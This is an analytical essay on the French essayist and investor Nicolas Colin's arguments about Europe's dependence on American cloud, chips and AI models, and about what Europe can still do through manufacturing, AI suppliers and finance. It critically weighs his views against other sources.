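# Nicolas Colin on European tech sovereignty in the age of AI

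## Nicolas Colin and Europe's reliance on American technology, up to 2022

Nicolas Colin is a French essayist, investor and former finance-ministry official who writes about technology, markets and public policy. He has long written about why Europe has produced no company on the scale of Google or Amazon, and so rents much of its digital infrastructure from the United States. Politicians call this a problem of technological (or digital) sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state, or of the EU, to obtain the technology it considers critical without depending one-sidedly on a foreign supplier. A state can buy abroad and still be sovereign in this sense, as long as it could switch suppliers. How much control this requires is disputed. The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy institute at Cambridge, warns that control alone does not make a continent resilient, and that trying to exclude American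 firms entirely may be a distraction.

### An official turned investor

Colin studied computer science at Télécom Bretagne and public administration at Sciences Po, then went to the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained much of France's senior civil service. He then joined the Inspection générale des finances, the finance ministry's audit corps, according to Platform.coop's *Nicolas Colin*. The corps appears in English-language biographies as "the French Treasury". He also sat on the board of the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, and tried to build a company in Paris, which went badly. Speaking to a Singapore audience in March 2019, he blamed partly himself and partly Paris, where he said starting a company was hard. The newsletter Parlons Futur published the interview as *Exclusive Q&A with Nicolas Colin*.

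In January 2013 Nicolas Colin and Pierre Collin, a member of France's highest administrative court, delivered an official report on taxing the digital economy. The same year Nicolas Colin founded The Family with Alice Zagury and Oussama Ammar. The firm took stakes in very young companies, taught their founders and introduced them to larger investors. The venture capital firm Index Ventures invested in it in 2013, as Colin recalls in *Drift Signal*. By 2019 The Family had more than 250 companies in its portfolio, most of them French, and offices in Paris, London, Berlin and Brussels. Colin worked on policy, and The Family describes him as the partner who spent his time educating Europe's economic leaders. His newsletter European Straits, which later became Drift Signal, was part of that work. He has written it since early 2017, according to his profile page, *Nicolas Colin*. He is now head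 of research at Vsquared, a venture capital firm in Munich, according to the firm's *Nicolas Colin*.

Colin knows both government ministries and startups, which is rare among people who write on this subject. He also argued for European startups during these years while his firm owned shares in them.

### Four layers of technology

A hospital that uses AI to summarise patient notes relies on chips, a cloud, a model and an application. The chips do the calculating. A cloud provider fills data centres with them and rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Developers use that computing power, known as compute, to train and run the model. The application is the program the doctor sees on screen. Europe's position differs from layer to layer.

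American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them. Europe's strength is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. But *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026), from the Lausanne business school IMD, treats the Dutch ban on exporting ASML's most advanced machines to China as a case of Europe following geopolitical limits it did not set. IMD also puts Europe's imports of American AI chips at $40 billion. The EU pledged to buy that amount in its August 2025 trade statement with Washington, so the figure is probably safer to read as a commitment than as yearly imports. TechCentral.ie points out that the ordinary servers in a "sovereign" European cloud also still run on Intel and AMD processors, each with a built-in management processor whose closed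 code European governments do not control.

The best figures on Europe's reliance on American technology are for cloud infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as the hyperscalers, held nearly two-thirds of the European market in 2024, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). European providers held 15%, down from 22% in 2017. For 2025, EUISS puts the three American companies' share at more than two-thirds. *European Digital Sovereignty*, a mid-2025 essay on the hyperscalers, gives 72%, but that includes smaller American suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

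European cloud providers' revenues rose in these years, but the market grew faster, and most of the new spending went to American companies. Annales des Mines' *La guerre du cloud doit avoir lieu !* (2023) valued the European market at €63 billion in 2021 and found that the three American hyperscalers took 70% of its growth. OVHcloud, IONOS and Scaleway, three of the best-known European providers, now take in about €2.6 billion a year together, against perhaps $55 billion for the hyperscalers in Europe. The $55 billion is a rough estimate from *European Digital Sovereignty*, because the hyperscalers publish no regional breakdown. The same essay estimates that duplicating the capacity Europeans already rent from them would require about €50 billion of new investment every year.

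This dependence raises two worries. The first is that American authorities can demand data from American companies under statutes such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, even when the data is stored in Frankfurt or Paris. The second is that someone in Washington might have a service switched off. EUISS cites the suspected suspension of the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, though Microsoft's president denied that the company had cut off services to the court.

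Europe's dependence on American models is newer and at least as great. American companies make most of the frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral in Paris, is far smaller than its American rivals. Access can also depend on politics, as Meyers showed in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) with the example of a US order barring Anthropic from giving foreigners its strongest models. Europe has successful applications of its own, such as SAP in business software and Spotify in music, but most Europeans use American products to search, message and run their phones.

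### Andromède and Gaia-X

None of this surprised European governments. "We have been on the sovereignty topic for the past 20 years," OVHcloud's chief executive, Benjamin Revcolevschi, said in The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025). France made the first large attempt in 2011 with Andromède, a state-funded plan for a French alternative to the American clouds. The state planned to back a single consortium, but the industrial partners fell out, and in 2012 it put €75 million into each of two rivals: Cloudwatt, led by the telephone company Orange with the defence group Thales, and Numergy, led by the telephone company SFR with the computer maker Bull. Neither found enough customers. Within a few years Orange had absorbed Cloudwatt and SFR had absorbed Numergy, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020. OVH, which already ran a cloud business, had stayed outside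 the scheme.

The French and German economy ministers presented the second attempt, Gaia-X, in June 2020. It was an association that would write common rules and labels so that customers could combine services from several providers and move their data between them. This avoided Andromède's mistake of building capacity before anyone had asked for it, but Gaia-X added no cloud capacity of its own, and hyperscalers could meet its rules as well as any other provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, as did Huawei and Alibaba from China. Scaleway, a founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that the project was entrenching the existing market.

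Meanwhile, a dispute had begun over how to certify cloud services. In December 2020 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft scheme for grading their security, and the European Commission then asked for a clause to keep the most sensitive data out of reach of foreign law. The clause would require providers at the highest grade to be headquartered in Europe and majority European-owned. In July 2022 seven member states, among them Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, signed a paper against it. France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported it. According to EUISS, the split arose partly because the Netherlands and Poland had agreements with hyperscalers, while French companies had invested heavily in meeting France's own standard, SecNumCloud. ENISA dropped the clause in 2024, and as of November 2025 the EU had not adopted the scheme.

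Explanations for the failures vary. The internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim blames mostly French decisions. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (Krim, 2023), he points to the decline of the telecoms equipment industry, the running-down of the state's own computing, and a growth model that relied on American platforms. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded that it was too late to build systematic challengers to the American providers. He wanted Europe to keep a domestic industry for the most sensitive uses and buy the rest.

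### From taxing platforms to defending founders

Colin's first book, *L'Âge de la multitude* (2012), written with the entrepreneur Henri Verdier, was an attempt to educate the French elite. Colin thought they did not take startups seriously and would therefore never have a Google of their own. The book's central idea is that in the digital economy there is more power outside organisations than inside them. Ordinary people now own powerful computers and phones and connect with one another. A company that serves them well receives data, reviews and even labour in return, and uses these to improve the product, which brings in more people. Leaders of companies and public bodies had mostly missed this, according to La Fonda's *L'âge de la multitude*, a reading note on the second edition.

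Collin and Colin (2013) applied the idea to tax in an official report, *Mission d'expertise sur la fiscalité de l'économie numérique*. They argued that the users of an application work for its owner without pay, since their data is used directly in production. French users helped to create the profits of American platforms, and French public spending on schools and networks helped those users, but the profits went to tax havens. Treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which meant premises and staff. Collin and Colin wanted to extend the term to any company that regularly and systematically tracks users in the country.

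Changing the treaties would take years of negotiation. In the meantime, they proposed a French tax on the use of such data, based on a "predator pays" principle modelled on "polluter pays". It would fall on companies that kept their users' data to themselves and made it hard to take elsewhere. They also asked for easier market financing of young companies and an active industrial policy.

Although the remit was tax, much of the report is about dependence. Collin and Colin expected software companies to enter tourism, banking, cars and health in turn, take control of one strategic link in each supply chain, and move the profit margin abroad. At a hearing of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, Colin objected to the phrase "digital revolution". He said the revolution had already happened, and that talking as if it were still to come was an excuse for doing nothing. The senators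 preferred the report's analysis to its proposed tax. In its own report, their finance committee asked which data the tax would cover and how anyone would value it, and noted that Collin and Colin had given no estimate of the revenue. The committee also feared that French companies would pay while foreign ones failed to declare.

Six years later, Colin made a complaint about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, that was similar to the senators' objection to his data tax. He said in the Parlons Futur interview that Europeans had designed the GDPR to regulate American companies, and that strict rules of that kind weigh most on small firms trying to enter a market. He did not connect this complaint with his own tax proposal.

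In the same interview, an audience member asked why Europe had no Google or Facebook. Colin gave two reasons. The first was that Europe is fragmented. Its languages, cultures and rules differ so much that a product that works in France may fail in Germany, and the single market exists only in some industries. The second was that Europeans have "too good a life", while Americans face more severe problems and their entrepreneurs build companies to solve them. He gave the example of Lambda School, which trained programmers without upfront fees because student debt was crushing young Americans. This second reason seems much weaker. Many countries have severe problems but have not produced a Google, and in 2024 the US consumer-finance regulator penalised Lambda School, by then renamed BloomTech, for deceiving students about the cost of its loans. Fragmentation is the more convincing reason. Colin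 attributed the rise of Alibaba and Tencent partly to the size of their home market, and a small home market would hold a company back in the same way.

Colin explains the American lead by increasing returns. He defines a technology company as one that gives customers an exceptional experience, constantly collects data and other resources from them, and gets better as it grows. Telephone companies don't meet this definition, however many computers they own. Colin appears to have written nothing on Andromède or Gaia-X in these years, but his definition explains fairly well what went wrong with Andromède, since the state entrusted its cloud to two telephone companies and split a national market between them. EUISS also attributes the hyperscalers' lead to economies of scale, network effects and the huge upfront investment required.

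His remedy was still vague. He argued that Europe should stop copying Silicon Valley, study how Asian companies had grown, and perhaps look for industries in which fragmentation is an advantage. "No one has done that work," he said, and promised a book on it.

He was more hopeful in an essay from Donald Trump's first term, reposted by Advisorpedia as *The End of Global Trade*. Colin argued that American technology companies need the whole world as their market because their heavy investments pay off only at the largest scale. Trump had abandoned the trade agreements that would have opened foreign markets to them, Didi had driven Uber out of China, and Grab had driven it out of Southeast Asia. Colin thought the Americans were already retreating from Europe too, which would leave local founders free to serve European consumers, even if they built no global giants. "I haven't been this optimistic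 in years," he wrote. But he also said that Europe matters more to American companies once Asia closes to them, which gives them a reason to fight for it rather than retreat. They did not retreat in the cloud, where European providers' share of their home market fell from 22% in 2017, Trump's first year in office, to 15% in 2024. Colin, however, was thinking of consumer businesses and made no forecast about the cloud.

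In February 2020, Colin published *A Social Contract for an Entrepreneurial Age*, which was about the welfare state rather than a European way of building companies. His criticism of leaders had sharpened since 2012. In a statement on the page for the book at its publisher, Odile Jacob, he wrote that many elected officials, executives, academics and journalists now regarded digital entrepreneurs as "barbarians" and tried to hold them back instead of helping them. He had experienced some of this himself when the head of Paris's leading taxi company sued him. But he thought the companies also had a duty, because they could thrive only if they helped society understand the digital economy and invent institutions that spread its benefits. He attributed the mistrust to the failure of the old safety net of steady jobs, social insurance and unions, which no longer protected people.

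Throughout this period, Colin treated software as the centre of the economy and founders as the people Europe most needed. In 2013 he had been captivated by the American investor Marc Andreessen's idea that software was "eating the world", meaning that software companies were taking over one industry after another. By 2019 he had started to ask whether manufacturing still mattered, according to *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, a Hidden Forces podcast page about his later work, and he eventually concluded that it did.

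## 2023 to early 2025: why Colin thinks Europe fell behind

In 2021 Colin still believed that Europe could grow its own technology giants. That September he wrote that investors had long assumed Silicon Valley's way of building them was the only one, but China had since found another, so there was presumably a European way still undiscovered. He was looking for it in Europe's cities, which he had found Americans admire more than anything else on the continent. A week later he welcomed a run of record funding rounds for French startups, but warned that France's success in the industrial age did not guarantee success in the next one. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Drift Signal* reproduces both newsletters.

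His tone changed within months. In *Can the European tech ecosystem withstand the inevitable downturn?* (Colin, 2022), he warned that tech funding was cooling and that interest rates would probably rise. The Family had stopped investing in 2021, and Colin put his newsletter aside for about two years while he restructured the firm. In 2023, according to Hidden Forces, he declared that "the door is closing on startups". He returned to regular writing in early 2025 and developed this view into Late-Cycle Investment Theory, which claims that computing and networks are now a mature technology, so strategy, finance and manufacturing matter more than startup innovation. His firm's earlier withdrawal from investing may have influenced his view, but venture funding did fall across the whole industry in 2022.

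*Le décrochage technologique européen, fatalité ou sursaut ?* (Colin, 2025) is his fullest account of Europe's lag and dates from the same return to writing. It explains why Europe lost the 2010s and why he thinks the contest has since changed. The essay first appeared in his English newsletter, and a French review published it on 10 February 2025, as political leaders gathered in Paris for a summit on AI.

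### A market divided by language

In Colin's view, Europe made a serious attempt to compete with the United States and China in the 2010s and got Spotify, "and that's about it". Other companies retreated to their home markets or became national champions unknown abroad. Some collapsed, including Wirecard in payments, Infarm in indoor farming and Northvolt in batteries.

People in the industry usually blame over-regulation, a lack of funding and a cautious attitude, the three complaints that Sifted's *Does Europe need to be more like the US?* (2025) had reported a month earlier. Colin adds the poor transfer of research from universities to companies and a shortage of persevering founders, an explanation he credits to the British investor Ian Hogarth. He thinks the main problem is fragmentation, which he had already named in 2019. American companies cope easily with laws that differ from state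 to state, but differences in language and culture are much harder to overcome. Even Sifted, a news site that covers the whole continent, publishes its startup reports country by country. In his view, Brexit, complete in 2021, ended any hope of a single European startup scene.

The collapses he lists are poor evidence for this. Wirecard was an accounting fraud, and Northvolt had orders from large carmakers but could not make enough cells. Colin's conversation with Martin Mignot of Index Ventures, published later in 2025, is more useful. Index had studied how hundreds of European companies expanded to America. Mignot said that game makers such as Supercell can sell to the world from Helsinki, because app stores and online advertising reach players everywhere. A startup selling software to businesses usually has to move its founders to San Francisco. Language and culture therefore seem to matter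 most where a company needs salespeople and close contact with customers, and much less where people download the product.

Taiwan is harder for Colin to explain. Hogarth (2024) pointed out in *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?* that Taiwan has 24 million people, yet its ten largest technology companies have produced more value than the EU's. Its tiny home market did not hold it back, because it sells chips to companies around the world, much as ASML sells its machines from the Netherlands. Fragmentation explains well why Europe has no Amazon, but it explains much less about chips, which don't need to be translated, or about AI models, since the same chatbot can serve customers in Lisbon and Helsinki.

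Hogarth's explanation also has a weakness. Mignot named Stripe, Datadog and Duolingo as companies that European founders started in the United States. Europe evidently produces founders who persevere, and some of them leave. That fits Colin's view better than Hogarth's, although it doesn't show whether they left for the customers or the money.

Colin calls over-regulation a wrong diagnosis. He had already written in October 2020 that the main difference between Europe and America was "not about more or less regulation", according to MyPodcastData's *Explorez tous les épisodes de Drift Signal*. His 2025 essay offers no argument beyond the comparison with American states, but the order of events supports him. Google, Amazon and Facebook had already won the European market when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the GDPR cannot be why Europe had no rival to them.

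He is less consistent about regulation than the essay suggests. In December 2025 he told Hidden Forces (2025) that Europe was fragmented in many ways, and he named regulations first. A summary of his paper on the late cycle in the newsletter Your Daily Eko lists the GDPR and AI regulation among the constraints that have made innovation less rewarding. In 2019 he had complained that strict rules hurt small companies most. These statements are consistent if he rejects the amount of regulation as an explanation for Europe's lag, but not the differences in regulation between countries. A startup can comply with one strict rulebook more easily than with 27 versions of it. In his 2024 report, Draghi counted more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, a complaint about both over-regulation and fragmentation.

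### Family wealth and deep markets

Colin's other explanation is money. He starts with geography, following the American analyst Peter Zeihan: two oceans protect the United States, it has plenty of natural resources, and immigration keeps its workforce growing. This security lets the federal government leave entrepreneurs unusually free.

He then turns to finance. Joe Studwell's *Asian Godfathers*, a book about Southeast Asian tycoons, reminded him of what he had seen in France and Germany. Colin concludes that a few rich families with a closed network of relationships dominate capitalism in almost every country. He considers the United States the main exception, and Britain and China partial ones. He quotes Byrne Hobart, a former hedge fund analyst whom he had interviewed in 2021 about the strength of American finance. Hobart argues that an American company can raise money at every stage,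 from the first cheque to the stock market listing, and can get insured against almost any risk.

According to Colin, this depth makes American venture capital possible. Once investors have put as much as they want into conventional investments, they always have some money left to bet on something unproven. In Europe, a small number of families hold much of the wealth, so fewer investors compete to place money and less of it reaches risky companies. Fragmentation makes this worse, because a venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and relies on one or two enormous successes to pay for the rest. A company that cannot grow beyond France or Germany will rarely become that large, so the fund has little reason to back it.

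The link between market size and venture capital is the strongest part of Colin's argument. His claim about families is much weaker, and he gives no figures for it. South Korea, which he presents as a model for Europe at the end of the same essay, industrialised through family conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. Sweden also fits the claim poorly. The Wallenberg family has controlled many of its largest companies for generations, yet the country produced Spotify, the one European success Colin names.

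Other writers agree that European capital markets are shallow but explain it differently. Philippe and Marques (2025), in *Europe's 19,3 Trillion Capital Shortfall*, blame too little long-term saving. A commentary from the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, blames households' deep aversion to risk, which it argues no technical reform of the markets will fix. Both explanations seem at least as plausible as Colin's. Pension funds are among the main investors in American venture capital, and a country that pays pensions directly from taxes and contributions has much less pension money to invest, whoever owns its large companies.

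Some of the missing money has since arrived. European AI companies raised a record $21.8 billion in 2025, 58% more than the year before, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). In it, an investor also rejects regulation as the explanation for Europe's lag, but complains that much of the capital is tied to seven American corporations. The European total is small by American standards. In March 2025, OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round, almost twice as much.

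### AI as a contest of money and chips

Colin's view of AI depends on a theory of why startups succeed, which he takes from the investor Jerry Neumann. Established companies have more money, staff and customers than a startup, so they should normally win. They lose when a technology or market is so uncertain that they prefer to stay out. Founders with little to lose can then take a dominant position in a market nobody has explored, and defend it once the uncertainty has gone.

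Colin finds hardly any uncertainty in computing today. Everybody knows how to digitise a business. Even AI proved surprisingly predictable, as all the large technology companies released their own models within months of ChatGPT's launch. Success then depended on financial power and access to chips, which favoured established companies. Colin concludes that the startup model of the 2010s is becoming a relic, though he adds that this was true "at least until" the recent breakthrough by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

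The current leaders in AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are a problem for this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic began as startups, in 2015 and 2021. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had the money and the chips, but none of them makes a leading model.

Colin's answer, in a mid-2025 passage quoted in Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025), is that ChatGPT came from a company with Microsoft's vast computing power behind it, not from "a garage startup". He is right that nobody could have built these companies cheaply, and OpenAI's $40 billion round shows how much outside money it still needs. But his account starts too late. In 2017 Google researchers published the design on which today's language models rest, and for five years Google did not turn it into a popular chatbot. It was very uncertain whether such a product would work and whether it would embarrass its owner. OpenAI took the risk, as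 Neumann's theory says a startup should, and had removed most of the uncertainty by the time Colin looked for it.

It seems fairer to say that money and chips are necessary but not sufficient, which is nearly as discouraging for Europe as Colin's own version. *Europe 2031*, a scenario essay, puts American computing capacity at 17.3 gigawatts in January 2025, more than twelve times Europe's 1.4. Hugo Le Picard (2025), of the French institute Ifri, observed that the American giants are in an investment race in which none dares slow down, even at the risk of building too much. In *Digital Revolution, Economic Upheaval* (Le Picard, 2026), he adds that Europe understood too late how much physical infrastructure AI would require.

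DeepSeek's R1 model offered some hope in January 2025. It reportedly cost a fraction of what American developers spent and performed almost as well. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Nearly two years later, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Developers with less money can evidently follow closely, but none has yet taken the lead, so Colin was sensible to leave the question open.

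### Perez's model and the 1970s

Colin bases this explanation on a theory of history from the economist Carlota Perez, whom he knows personally. Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the Industrial Revolution, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology, which began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each revolution is a group of connected technologies, usually with a cheap input such as oil or microchips and a new infrastructure, that together change the whole economy.

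Each revolution has two halves, installation and deployment, which each last twenty to thirty years (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). During installation, investors pour money into the new technology and speculate on it until a bubble forms and bursts. Perez, as quoted by Stratechery, describes the revolution at the start of this period as "a small fact and a big promise". During deployment, governments and companies adapt their institutions and the technology spreads through the economy. Deployment begins with fast growth, which Perez calls synergy, and ends in maturity, when markets fill up and investors start looking for the next revolution.

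Colin places the present in a phase of maturity. He told Hidden Forces that the most important sign is that the winners are known. Amazon, Google and others secured their positions in the 2010s and are now collecting the profits. He regards AI as more computing and more networks, and takes its rapid adoption as proof that it is not radical, because people understood it at once. According to Just Two Things, he also said in 2025 that nobody recognises a real revolution when it starts, whereas the arrival of AI was almost choreographed.

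The speed of ChatGPT's adoption is weak evidence of how much AI will change things. ChatGPT spread quickly because hundreds of millions of people already had a phone and an internet connection, which shows how much AI relies on existing infrastructure.

Colin illustrates maturity by comparing today with the 1970s, when the age of oil and mass production was ending. Investors then crowded into the "Nifty Fifty", large American companies they considered safe. They now crowd into the "Magnificent Seven", which made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500's value when he wrote. Factories and suburban life had reached their limits then, as smartphones and the cloud have now. Inflation returned both times, and Colin thinks this is because new money pushes up prices instead of output once a technology stops raising productivity.

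Colin thinks innovation continues in such periods. In the 1970s, Toyota's lean production made factories far more efficient, shipping containers cut the cost of trade, France built its nuclear power stations, and the American financier Michael Milken created a market in high-yield bonds that paid for the restructuring of old industries. These gave mass production decades of further growth without replacing it. He expects AI to do for computing what lean production did for factories.

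The inflation parallel was already doubtful in February 2025 and looks weaker now. Euro-area inflation had fallen from over 10% in late 2022 to about 2.5%, and no new technology had brought it down. Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic explain the episode better. The stock market parallel is ambiguous because Nvidia is one of the Magnificent Seven and investors prize it for its AI chips, so part of the concentration is a bet on something they think is new. The collapse in startup funding, which Colin suspected was permanent, has reversed, at least in European AI.

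Perez supports half of Colin's case. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024), she argues that AI belongs to the information-technology revolution because it depends on the internet and microprocessors. She compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries without starting a revolution of their own. But plastics took off in the 1930s, in the middle of the age of mass production, and she places the present at a similar point in the information-technology revolution. Today's populism, inequality and new monopolies remind her of the years before the welfare state and the long post-war boom. She thinks the golden age of computing is still to come, if governments build the institutions for it.

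Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* offers a third dating, using the same model to argue that AI is the core of a new revolution. Colin's dating fits the calendar slightly better, since fifty or sixty years from 1971 ends between 2021 and 2031, but Perez says that this revolution has lasted much longer than the earlier ones. The model cannot settle the matter by itself, because it has been used to liken the present to the 1930s, to the 1970s and to the start of a new revolution.

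The answer matters a great deal for Europe. If Perez is right, most of the benefits of computing are still ahead, and Europe could gain a large share of them with good institutions. If Colin is right, the chance to build a European Google has passed, and Europe should concentrate on using and improving what others have invented. If AI is a new revolution, Europe is starting it with a twelfth of America's computing capacity, and the harm from its weakness in models and chips has barely begun to show.

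The technical evidence does not look like a plateau. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the best model of the time had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the pace might have quickened in 2024. Lean production never improved at anything like that rate. Colin could reply that METR mostly tests software work, and that a mature technology such as computing can still improve quickly in its own field.

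Some economic forecasts fit Colin's view better. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years, though he based this on what AI could do at the time. A revolution should eventually raise productivity by more than that, but so should the efficiency breakthrough that Colin compares to Toyota's. Productivity gains from computers were also slow to appear. In 1987, sixteen years after the microprocessor was introduced, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

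## 2025 and 2026: what Colin thinks Europe can still achieve

In February 2025, Colin argued that Europe is a developing economy in computing, much like South Korea in the 1970s. South Korea did not invent the car, but it learned to make cars well and sold them abroad. Colin wants Europe to take the same approach to digital technology by mastering and improving what exists, spending capital sparingly, and no longer chasing breakthroughs at any price.

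He first made the comparison in 2019, in an essay now available on Advisorpedia as *Europe Is a Developing Economy*. It borrows three policies from Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works*, a book about why Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China grew rich while Malaysia and Thailand stalled. The first is land reform, which let small farmers keep what they produced. Colin's modern version is cheaper city housing, because local services now employ the most people, many of whom cannot afford to live near their customers. The second is "export discipline", under which the state supports a company only if it succeeds abroad. The third is financial repression, rules that keep savings at home and steer them into chosen industries, even when foreign assets pay better.

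The 2025 essay keeps export discipline and financial repression. It now compares land reform to the promotion of self-employment, and names renewable energy, modern infrastructure, advanced digital services and semiconductors as the industries Colin has in mind. In 2019 he expected this to produce European technology giants, but he no longer does.

In 2019 he also asked whether European leaders could carry this out, and answered, "Honestly, I don't think so." That still seems right. South Korea's military government controlled the banks, whereas the EU treaties forbid most restrictions on moving capital, even to countries outside the EU. Governments could offer tax breaks for investing in Europe, but these would be much weaker. In December 2025 Colin told Hidden Forces that he expected Western governments to turn to financial repression anyway, to reduce their heavy debts. That would do little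 for his plan, because the savings would go into government bonds instead of factories.

### Parts makers for AI

When markets stop growing, companies can gain sales only by taking them from one another, so the efficiency Colin expects from AI becomes more valuable. He thinks the typical new company will be a specialised AI supplier within a larger industrial supply chain, like the Japanese parts makers behind Toyota's success, rather than a technology giant.

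Toyota bought many of its parts from a small group of companies, owned shares in several of them and worked with their engineers for decades. One supplier, Denso, came to know more about car electronics than Toyota did. A European AI supplier might similarly learn to spot faulty welds for a carmaker, or to predict when a turbine will need repair. Its advantage would be years of data from machines that the makers of general chatbots have never seen. Colin's essay names no company that already works this way, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument, calling AI in robotics, manufacturing and chemistry a historic second chance for Europe.

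Parts makers need successful customers, however. Denso grew because its main customer, Toyota, was expanding around the world. A supplier to Volkswagen, which agreed in December 2024 to cut 35,000 German jobs by 2030, has worse prospects. Colin thinks that Europe gave up manufacturing without capturing technology and is now "stranded between paradigms", according to Hidden Forces. If he were right, his AI suppliers would have few customers, but he probably exaggerates, because manufacturing still produces about 15% of the EU's output, against about 10% in the United States.

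### The double bind

Colin published the essay three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He expected Trump to combine tariffs with deregulation, which would hurt European companies in both markets. Tariffs would make it harder to sell to Americans from Europe, so companies would have to invest in the United States on American terms. Meanwhile, American companies, protected at home and backed by their government, would compete harder in Europe. He also feared their owners' political power, citing Elon Musk's interventions in German and British politics. He advised Europe to use its capital more productively, export more and send less of its savings to American markets, rather than retaliate with tariffs.

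The forecast held up well. In the trade statement of August 2025, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods and promised to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Under the statement, European companies were also expected to invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028. Software companies have less to fear because these tariffs apply to goods. After talking to Martin Mignot of Index Ventures, Colin concluded that Americans barely think about Europe, so European founders would not face the political backlash they dread.

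But the more accurate Colin's forecast is, the harder his plan will be to carry out. South Korea grew rich partly by selling to an open American market. Colin wants Europe to rely on exports just as that market becomes harder to enter and China, with a yearly trade surplus of more than $1 trillion, competes for customers elsewhere. Europeans could sell more to one another, but they would face the fragmentation he blames for Europe's lag.

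### Manufacturing, China and the grid

Manufacturing has become central to Colin's thinking since early 2025. On his podcast that year, he argued that software was becoming a commodity and that winning now depended on hardware. He attributes China's strength partly to "process knowledge", the practical know-how of running a production line, which he thinks Western economies largely abandoned as they turned to finance.

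Batteries are good evidence for this. Vsquared Deep Brief, the newsletter of the firm where Colin has worked since February 2026, examined fourteen Western battery companies that collapsed between January 2025 and April 2026 after raising over $20 billion. According to its article *The Learning Curve You Cannot Buy*, the companies could buy most of their machinery from China, but the knowledge of how to run it stayed inside companies such as CATL and LG. LG and Samsung had spent most of a decade making batteries for camcorders and laptops before they attempted cars. The Western companies began with car batteries, which are far more demanding, and a new line typically scraps 15% to 30% of its output in its first years. Vsquared invests in manufacturing startups, so it has an interest in the subject, but its account explains Northvolt's failure better than fragmentation does.

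In the December 2025 interview, Colin discussed how Europe could acquire such knowledge by inviting Chinese companies into joint ventures and learning from them, as China once learned from Western companies. He admitted that people who know China doubt Europeans would show the same drive. China may also be less willing to share what it knows than Apple was, and it already restricts exports of its most advanced batteries.

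Colin told Hidden Forces that the hard task now was electrifying the whole economy, rather than building new AI models. He has a "hunch" that the next technological revolution will be the programmable grid, an electricity network in which software balances many small sources, such as solar panels. Europe would not need to lead it. France has never led a technological revolution, he said, but "we are good followers". The hunch came from a conversation with the China analyst Arthur Kroeber and two articles he read around the same time, which is weak evidence for an industrial strategy. Electrification would still be worthwhile without a revolution, because it reduces oil and gas imports, but Europe would come to depend on China if the equipment and its software came from there.

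### New money

Colin expects finance to change as much as industry. He sees an opening like the one high-yield bonds filled in the 1970s, because few companies are going public and more money is moving through private markets.

The new element is tokenisation, which means recording a share, a bond or a currency as a digital token that carries the rules for its own transfer. Banks now keep separate ledgers and must constantly reconcile them. Colin thinks this will become unworkable once AI agents make huge numbers of small payments to one another, and he expects replacing the current system to take about fifteen years. In Currency of Power, the newsletter he founded in 2025 with Marieke Flament, he follows stablecoins, tokens that usually keep the value of one dollar. He compares them to the oil trade of the 1970s, which gave every importing country a reason to hold dollars, and he thinks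 Washington now promotes stablecoins for the same purpose.

Others see this as a threat to Europe. *Cryptomercantilism vs. Monetary Sovereignty* (van 't Kloos, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends promoting the euro's international role in response. Silicon Continent's *Towards digital dollarization?* warns that widespread payment in dollar tokens would weaken the European Central Bank's control over the economy and leave Europe more dependent on American financial infrastructure. Colin is more interested in who will host the new system. He named London, New York, Hong Kong, Dubai and Abu Dhabi as candidates, none of them in the EU. Tokens alone would also do little for Europe's shallow capital markets, because an investor in a tokenised Italian company would still have to deal with Italian tax and insolvency law.

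### French reactors, American licence

Colin's examples from the 1970s include France's nuclear power stations, which he credits with making the country energy-independent while the oil shocks were badly damaging other countries. He does not mention that the technology was American.

In 1969, France dropped its own gas-cooled reactor design in favour of the American company Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactor, which the French manufacturer Framatome built under licence. In 1974, after the first oil shock, the government launched a huge construction programme, and the state electricity company EDF ordered dozens of nearly identical reactors. Framatome adapted the design as it built them. A more equal agreement replaced the licence in 1981, and the next generation of reactors was French.

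This supports Colin's argument better than his own account does, because France became largely independent of its supplier by mastering a foreign design. But he overstates the result. Nuclear power supplied only about a quarter of French electricity in 1980, so both oil shocks hit France hard. French cars still run mostly on imported oil, and France also imports its uranium, though it can buy it from several countries.

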